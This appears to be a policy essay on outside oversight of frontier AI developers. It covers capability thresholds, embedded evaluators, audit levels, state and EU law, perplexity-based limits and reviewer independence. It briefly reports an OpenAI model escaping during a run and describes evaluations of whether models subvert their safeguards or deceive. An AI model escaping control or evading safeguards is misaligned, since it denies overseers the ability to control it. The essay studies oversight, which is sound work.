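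The objection applies to some parts of a threshold more than others. Good test questions change with every new model, but the amount of harm the public will tolerate does not. An authority could therefore fix the harm, the baseline, the tolerated increase and the consequence of crossing, and leave the proxy tests to a technical body that revises them every few months. For Heron, the rule might be that a model crosses the threshold if it raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by more than 3 in 100, compared with the tools of 2021. The technical body would choose the test questions and pass mark that stand in for this rule, and would have to publish the pass mark before anyone tested the model.

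Until a public threshold exists, the authority could use the companies' own. A developer could tighten its published threshold at any time, but would have to give, say, 60 days' notice before loosening it, and the authority could refuse. Google would then have had to defend dropping "an order of magnitude" from its cyber threshold before it judged Gemini 3 Pro under the new wording. This would take the authority little work, because only a handful of companies publish such thresholds. But a company that knows it cannot easily loosen its thresholds will write vaguer ones from the start, so the power to refuse has to come with a minimum standard of precision.

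### Crossings and a published dissent

Suppose Larkfield tests Heron and gets a score of 148, while an outside team gets 163. A test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the higher score is the better guide unless the answers had leaked. A standing rule to use the higher score also removes the incentive for weak elicitation, because Larkfield gains nothing from a low score that somebody else will beat. Taking the higher of two noisy results will cause some false alarms, which are tolerable if a crossing triggers extra safeguards but much less so if it triggers a halt.

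The outsiders also need to be able to disagree publicly when the decision is made. Readers of Anthropic's August report waited twelve weeks to learn from METR that "less than a factor of 2" meant about 1.97. If METR had been able to attach a paragraph to the report, readers would have seen both descriptions at once.

A company can easily accept dissent that has no consequences. Google's rule on uncertain cases could change that if Larkfield could declare Heron below the threshold only when the outside measurers agreed. Otherwise, Larkfield would have to record that it could not rule out a crossing and apply the safeguards. The measurers would decide only whether Larkfield could rule out a crossing, not whether it could release Heron.

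Developers object, as McCandlish did over METR's findings, that this exposes secrets their rivals could use. But a verdict, a number and a statement of confidence reveal much less than the evidence behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, the regulator.

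Speed is a harder problem than secrecy. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on a single threshold. The work took two and a half full-time people, or about 0.6 of a working year in total, which would cost around $300,000 at $500,000 a year per specialist. That is about a thousandth of the $290 million that a month's delay costs in the earlier hypothetical example. But if a release had to wait all eleven weeks, the delay would cost more than $700 million on the same assumptions. A developer will therefore resist the wait more than the cost of evaluators.

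One response is to set a deadline, but that can easily make the check ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to test each model before its release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute points out that the testing requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. A developer would also gain by giving access slowly, so the clock should start only when the evaluators confirm that they have everything they asked for.

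The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released four major models a year, and each model needed as much work as METR's project for each of three thresholds, only about 36 full-time specialists could do all the work. They would have to be very good, and the companies are hiring the same people at salaries that governments rarely match.

The other response is to have outsiders in place before the question comes up. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company should host a permanent team of them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would check whether the company follows its own practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process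 as well as finished models. A team like this would see Heron's scores in the same week as Larkfield, but it might come to share the company's outlook after a year or two in the same building.

### Safeguards after release

The safeguard judgement differs from the other two because evidence keeps arriving after launch. The people Larkfield hires to attack Heron might have a month, but the public can attack it for as long as Larkfield sells it. An outside check that ends on launch day therefore misses most of the evidence.

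Before release, outside attackers need to test the version that customers will use, with its account checks and monitoring switched on. After release, auditors need to confirm that the same protections are still running on every route into the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when any of its assumptions stops being true. For example, an auditor might certify that Heron's filter runs on all traffic at its launch settings. If Larkfield then loosened the filter or opened a new route for contractors, the certificate would lapse and a new review would follow. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic went unnoticed for eleven months, and a certificate tied to coverage would have required someone to check.

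Incident reporting covers what testers and auditors didn't foresee, but it relies on the company to recognise an incident. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious ones. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the scope of this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty. That explanation is fair to OpenAI, but it also shows how easily a definition can leave incidents unreported.

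Near misses matter more than actual harm for this judgement. When OpenAI's model escaped on 20 September, the company's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. A regulator learns more about the safeguards from that delay than from the damage, so the duty to report should start when a safeguard fails, even if no one is hurt.

Secrecy is a stronger objection here than for crossings, because someone could hack the regulator and steal a list of unrepaired holes in Heron's filter. As a sensible compromise, the auditor could see everything on Larkfield's premises, the regulator could receive the holes that remain open after a fixed period, and the public could get the coverage and response times. Continuous checking also costs more than a single test, though some of it, such as a weekly test of the filter's coverage, is cheap to automate.

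Outside checks that rely on fixing or withdrawing a model after release do not work for open-weight models, because nobody can update the filters or recall the model once thousands of people have copied it to their own computers. The whole safeguard judgement therefore has to happen before release, and whoever does the outside check needs the power to block the release.

### How deep an audit has to go

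"Audit" can mean anything from a week with the company's documents to a permanent presence there. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice; recommended as the baseline for all frontier AI |
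| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Recommended as the near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and cover more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

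Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more auditing. Their view that the upper two levels are out of reach is more believable because it goes against that interest.

Brundage and colleagues do not assign levels to the three judgements, but their descriptions suggest how to. Reading a threshold requires no audit because the text is public. Judging a revision calls for AAL-2, because the auditor has to know whether staff had seen a new model's scores when they changed the wording, and the company would have to hand over internal messages and drafts to show this.

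AAL-1 may be enough for judging a crossing if the threshold concerns one model and a well-defined test, such as Heron's 200 questions. It is not enough for a threshold like Anthropic's on AI-accelerated research, which concerns the pace of research across the whole company and depends on models that nobody outside has seen. METR's work in autumn 2026, which included interviews and unreleased scores, looks much more like AAL-2.

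The safeguard judgement needs AAL-2 from the start, because Anthropic's filter gap and OpenAI's slow response to the September alert were both organisational failures around the safeguard.

No audit available today could assure a regulator that a developer isn't hiding anything, such as a second set of test results. That would require an AAL-4 audit. Until such audits exist, the law can only deter concealment by penalising false statements and protecting employees who report it.

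### What the existing rules cover

Set against the three judgements, the laws and agreements of late 2026 are concentrated at one end.

| Rule | Status | What outsiders do | Judgement it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Evaluators test models, with exceptions; the Commission can test and restrict them | Crossing and safeguards |
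| California, SB 53 | In force | The state receives incident reports | Safeguards, once they have failed |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The state receives incident reports | Safeguards, once they have failed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Auditors examine developers | Safeguards, depending on the audit's scope |
| California, SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | Approved verifiers assess developers that volunteer | Crossing or safeguards, by choice |
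| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Licensed verifiers would audit risk management | Safeguards |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor reviews internal controls | Safeguards |

Threshold placement does not appear in the last column because each of these rules either leaves the developer to write its own thresholds or does not cover them. The nearest thing to an exception is in Europe, where the Commission could find that a developer's risk tiers fall short of the developer's duties under the AI Act.

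The Commission has by far the strongest powers. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $65 billion in sales, the maximum is almost $2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation under SB 53. But the Commission cannot make an evaluator's objection block a release automatically, so a company can release a model over its evaluators' objections and wait to see whether the Commission acts.

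SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers in New York will also have to publish their safety protocols, and they will have to report incidents within 72 hours. Both laws help outsiders see whether a company has kept its commitments, but they don't help outsiders challenge the commitments themselves. The Illinois audits may have the same limit, because a company with a weak framework will pass if auditors measure it against that framework.

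The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further. According to the Institute for Law and AI, it would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The institute's main objection is about independence, because companies would choose and pay their own verifiers.

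California's SB 813 is law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the Institute for Law and AI writes that the bill failed this session. The legislative record, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), shows that the bill passed and that the Secretary of State chaptered it (entered it into the state's statutes) as Chapter 179 on 9 September 2026. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* gives the same date and chapter, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney announced the governor's signature in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

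The confusion probably comes from how much the bill changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final text has neither and lets a court treat an audit only as relevant evidence. The institute describes a bill that would have let developers earn protection from liability, and that bill did fail.

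The law that passed does not require developers to hire a verifier before releasing a model. An earlier draft had auditors assess whether a model met minimum requirements for safety and security, but under the final law they assess the company's internal controls, so a company could pass with excellent procedures and a dangerous model. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. California is therefore building up a supply of verifiers without yet requiring anyone to use them.

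The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

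### Proposals for shared thresholds

Two proposals published on 30 November 2026 address the lack of thresholds written by someone other than the developer. They are complementary, because Amodei concentrates on who would enforce a limit and OpenAI on what the limit would measure.

Amodei had called in June for mandatory outside testing in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research), with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. The Decoder reported that he compared this with the inspections an aircraft must pass before it flies. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five:

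- Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a third party it has approved, tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block a release, internal use or training.
- Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
- A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before the company uses it to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
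- The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

Several of these would fill gaps in the table above. The assessments would cover models that never reach customers, which is where the danger from accelerated research lies. The waiting period would leave time for an outside measurement of the crossing. METR's eleven weeks (77 days) fall inside the proposed range, but the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out on its own would not have been long enough.

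Somebody still has to define the levels in the fifth principle. Amodei would give the authorities the power to enforce them, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. His reported proposals contain no numbers for the levels, so the hardest part of setting thresholds would fall to whichever agency Congress chose. Some critics reject the approach altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". That bill also sets a threshold, with a ban as the only consequence, and a court would have to decide when a model had crossed it.

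OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could change over time, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests using perplexity to measure capability, alongside other evaluations. It does not name anyone to enforce the limits. In September it had written that governments should establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop.

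Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average error over the passage, so a lower number means better predictions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

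The measure is attractive as a basis for a threshold because it is a single number that a developer can track during training, before the model has any dangerous skill to test. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it on 22 November and argues that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as prediction improves. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

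But companies cannot yet compare their scores. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 800. One company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its model scores 0.80. The other's splits it into 800 tokens, so its model scores 1.00. Under a shared limit of 0.85, the first company would have to stop and the second could carry on. Companies also train on different mixtures of text and test on different passages. Pachocki concedes that comparison is difficult, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, and PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same point.

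Outsiders cannot verify the scores either. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. A neutral body could solve much of this by keeping a secret collection of new text, running each company's model on it inside the company's own systems, and dividing the error by the number of characters instead of tokens. But it would need access to the model as it was right after pretraining, which companies seldom allow.

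Even with a shared test, perplexity would reflect only pretraining, and a model can become far more capable afterwards by learning to reason step by step. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all the capability that OpenAI's models gained in between. A company near the limit could also stop pretraining just short of it and put its computing power into later stages of training. Perplexity would therefore need to be used, as OpenAI puts it, "alongside other evaluations", which bring back all the difficulties of proxy tests and elicitation.

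Even with a perfect measure, somebody would have to decide whether a developer had met the condition for going further. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a better successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that his proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI later narrowed the subject to monitoring in a post, but did not specify who would verify it. As it stands, each company would apply the shared threshold to itself, so commercial bias could affect its judgements of crossings and safeguards as much as it can now.

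The companies may not be free to settle this among themselves. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination on pace would be legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested using the White House accord for the discussion, since its signatories agreed to develop common standards. Talks there could produce a number fairly quickly, but enforcing it would require a law.

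## Judging whether the outside reviewer is independent

An outside reviewer can have the same conflict of interest as the company it reviews. If Larkfield chooses the reviewer, pays it and decides whether to invite it back, a finding that Heron is dangerous costs the reviewer money too. In the best-known case, from accounting, Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the firm ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

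Anyone who receives an outside report on a frontier model can ask six questions before reading its findings:

1. Who chose the reviewer, and who approved the individual people?
2. Who pays, in money or in kind, and would the payments stop after a bad report?
3. What may the reviewer see, and for how long?
4. Whom may the reviewer talk to, and does the company have to know about it?
5. Who can stop the report or remove parts of it?
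6. What ties do the reviewer's staff have to the company, such as shares, former jobs, friends or hopes of a future job?

### What the companies promised and what they signed

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September pledge to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to thezvi. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

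| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides its computing, devices and workspace |
| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with a few exceptions | Selected models and records that bear on each assessor's topic |
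| Whom may it talk to? | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Who can stop or cut the report? | No veto; cuts only in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for cuts; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What ties exist? | Friends, former colleagues and funders | The same for METR; earlier joint research for Apollo; a reported takeover approach to Goodfire |

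UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. METR, which has six people on site, is the only evaluator at the top level. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

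SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level, so Anthropic can withhold an outside opinion on biological weapons. This is one of the areas where Karnofsky described heavy pressure to deny that a threshold had been crossed. There is a good reason to withhold a detailed biological review, since it could help an attacker. But readers who see only the published reviews can't tell how many unfavourable ones there were. An auditor should ask for a list of every review Anthropic has commissioned, including the unpublished ones.

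At the top level, METR cannot see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or the models' architecture (how they are designed). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team's colleagues from checking how the team interpreted the evidence.

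Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Any embedded team will find operational independence hard to achieve, because the company provides its desks, laptops and data. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. An auditor should ask what else Accenture earns from Anthropic or from helping clients use Anthropic's models, just as Enron's shareholders should have asked what else Andersen earned from the company it audited.

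Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise in METR's case. CNA reports that METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. That covers most of what Amodei said embedded evaluators should do.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI gave each assessor a separate topic:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice.
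- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second, broader test of the company's monitoring still awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for this work is its own researchers.

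According to thezvi, Goodfire's task looks much like contract work, and none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The second objection is more serious because this check was the core of the September pledge. The assessments could help a reviewer judge OpenAI's safeguards against misbehaving models, but none tests whether a model has crossed the biological or cyber threshold. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with information on how test results are used in release decisions, which would bear much more directly on the company's judgements.

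Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's conditions, including that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the complete report, including findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public will not see.

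The rules on conversations may restrict the assessors more than the rules on documents. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo can establish the point independently.

Suppose a tester at Larkfield tells such a reviewer that a manager cut the elicitation short to meet a launch date. That would be evidence of bias, but under Apollo's rule the reviewer could publish it only if Larkfield confirmed it or the logs showed the same thing. If Larkfield refused to confirm it, the reviewer could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the tester had said. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee's remark may be wrong, but letting the company publish a reply beside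 the remark would serve the same purpose.

Short engagements add another pressure, because the reviewer may want the company to extend them. Apollo and Transluce both describe their work as a pilot, and each presumably hopes for a longer engagement afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo then accepted "scoped rules of access", and announced these terms seven weeks after that paper in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The title is accurate, and partial access may well be better than none. But Apollo's acceptance of these terms also suggests that an evaluator has little bargaining power when the company can refuse access.

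### The objections and OpenAI's reply

NPR collected the critics' objections in a report available as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. The last point matters a good deal for detecting commercial bias, since evidence of motive is much more likely to turn up there than in a test log. (An auditor should ask Anthropic whether the tools it has opened to METR include staff messages.)

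Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams, can choose which staff they meet and has set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article's strongest criticism is about time. METR and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With so little time, even a reviewer with excellent access may learn less than one who has moderate access for six months.

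OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The norms are indeed unsettled, but Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier, so OpenAI had an example to follow but chose narrower terms, at least for the first phase.

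### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and the company answered the next day.

The researchers say OpenAI gave their contact with outsiders as the reason for firing them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety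 organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say what the breach was.

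Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. An employer often has legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and an employee who has just lost a job isn't a neutral witness. Korbak says the dispute was about what he told METR, and OpenAI says it was about sensitive information. Both could be true if the company and its staff disagreed about what an employee may tell an evaluator.

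The dismissals can weaken outside review even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell evaluators less. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November, but its scope is narrower than METR proposed. Korbak now calls Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back. A written list of what staff may share, with a rule that nobody loses a job for sharing it, would protect employees and the company's secrets better than a general appeal to trust.

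### What redaction cost METR's readers

A redaction right is a developer's contractual power to remove information from an outside assessor's published report. METR's November report, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, shows how much readers could lose through such a right. METR did the work under terms older than October's, and in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

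Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It used this right fully and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

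thezvi notes that Anthropic cut the bottleneck analysis that METR's forecast of further acceleration depends on. The forecast is central to whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but an economist who doubts it cannot examine that analysis.

In September, Cotra (2026) had already explained why this matters in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in her own name. She argues that outsiders will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with using friendly ones. She thinks a careful reader can interpret METR's Hugging Face report about as well as she can, which isn't true of the November report on Anthropic.

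The October terms should allow fewer cuts, because the categories in press reports (customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture) are much narrower than the "any non-public information" of the older terms. Scores for unreleased models don't obviously belong in any of them. But the reports give these categories only as examples, so the full list may be longer, and Anthropic names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a good test, because readers can count the cuts and check whether METR thinks each one fits its category.

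When a company removes the evidence, readers have only the verdict, and how far they can trust it depends on who gave it. Suppose readers think Heron is as likely to have crossed a threshold as not, and an independent reviewer is right nine times in ten either way. A lenient reviewer also clears nine in ten models that haven't crossed the threshold, but clears six in ten that have.

| The reviewer's verdict | Chance of a crossing if the reviewer is independent | Chance of a crossing if the reviewer is lenient |
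|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed" | 10% | 40% |
| "Crossed" | 90% | 80% |

A reviewer's leniency toward the company therefore makes a reassuring verdict much less credible, but has far less effect on an alarming one. A reviewer with ties to the company who says its model is dangerous is nearly as believable as one without. The exception is an alarming finding that the company would like to advertise.

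### METR's funding and ties

The same reasoning applies to Gyges' case against METR. Doubts about METR's independence should lower confidence in its criticisms much less than confidence in its agreement that Anthropic's risks were low. Gyges made four objections in September, before Anthropic published its terms.

Gyges considers METR's personal ties its most serious conflict of interest. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' independence rules, which generally treat having lived with or dated the people one audits as a conflict.

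METR is funded by donations and had raised $71 million in six months by August, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. It says that it accepts no funding from companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. But it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges points out that tokens are worth cash. Using free tokens to test the company's own model seems harmless, since inspectors aren't expected to buy what they inspect. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies have provided access and tokens for its "evaluations, research, and engineering", which is a broader subsidy. An auditor could ask METR what the tokens would cost at list price, and what work would stop without them.

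Gyges also traces the donations to their source. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its direct tie to this funder, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the funder had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes that there is no proof. Even if that suspicion is wrong, donors with a stake in Anthropic have helped pay for the work of Anthropic's main evaluator.

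The other two objections are about size and power. METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people now embedded at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, so METR could hardly embed as many at every frontier developer. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't remove the supervisors whom regulators place inside it. Amodei had cited those supervisors as a precedent, and Anthropic now admits that the comparison is imperfect.

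The best evidence for METR's independence is its record. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator has. Criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, at least that time. This record doesn't show how METR would behave if a finding threatened to stop a major release, because that has not happened yet. The six embedded reviewers could easily remove some doubt by publishing signed statements about shares, former jobs, close relationships and job offers, and by promising not to join Anthropic for a few years.

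### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a reviewer no longer depends on the company it reviews. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

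For the plants in the new system, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the readings soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had therefore cleared at least 88% of the offending plants, and many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites. Audit firms that worked under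 both systems at once reported more honestly where the plant had not hired them, so dishonest individuals can't explain the difference.

The direction of the bias and its dependence on who pays probably carry over to frontier AI, since neither is specific to pollution, but the size of the bias may differ. A second engineer can repeat a pollution measurement the same week, whereas two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, and the dirtiest ones had good reason to fear an honest report. METR and Transluce already refuse payment from OpenAI, so the experiment's change to payment would alter less for them. OpenAI and Anthropic still control evaluators' access, whereas the Gujarat auditors did not have to negotiate for access to the chimneys they measured.

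The experiment also made all its changes at once, so a legislator can't tell from it how much of the gain came from random assignment, the pool or the checks. Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. If a lenient reviewer changed 10 of Heron's 200 test results and a second team reran 40 questions picked at random, the team would have about a 90% chance of rerunning at least one of the 10. A reviewer who knew this in advance would probably not change the results.

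### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The developer no longer picks or pays the reviewer | The developer still controls access |
| Random assignment | A reviewer can't win more work by being lenient | It needs enough qualified reviewers |
| Licensing | Reviewers need a minimum of skill, and can lose their licence | Developers may still pick and pay |
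| Mandatory insurance | Whoever assesses the risk loses money by underrating it | Losses far larger than the policy |

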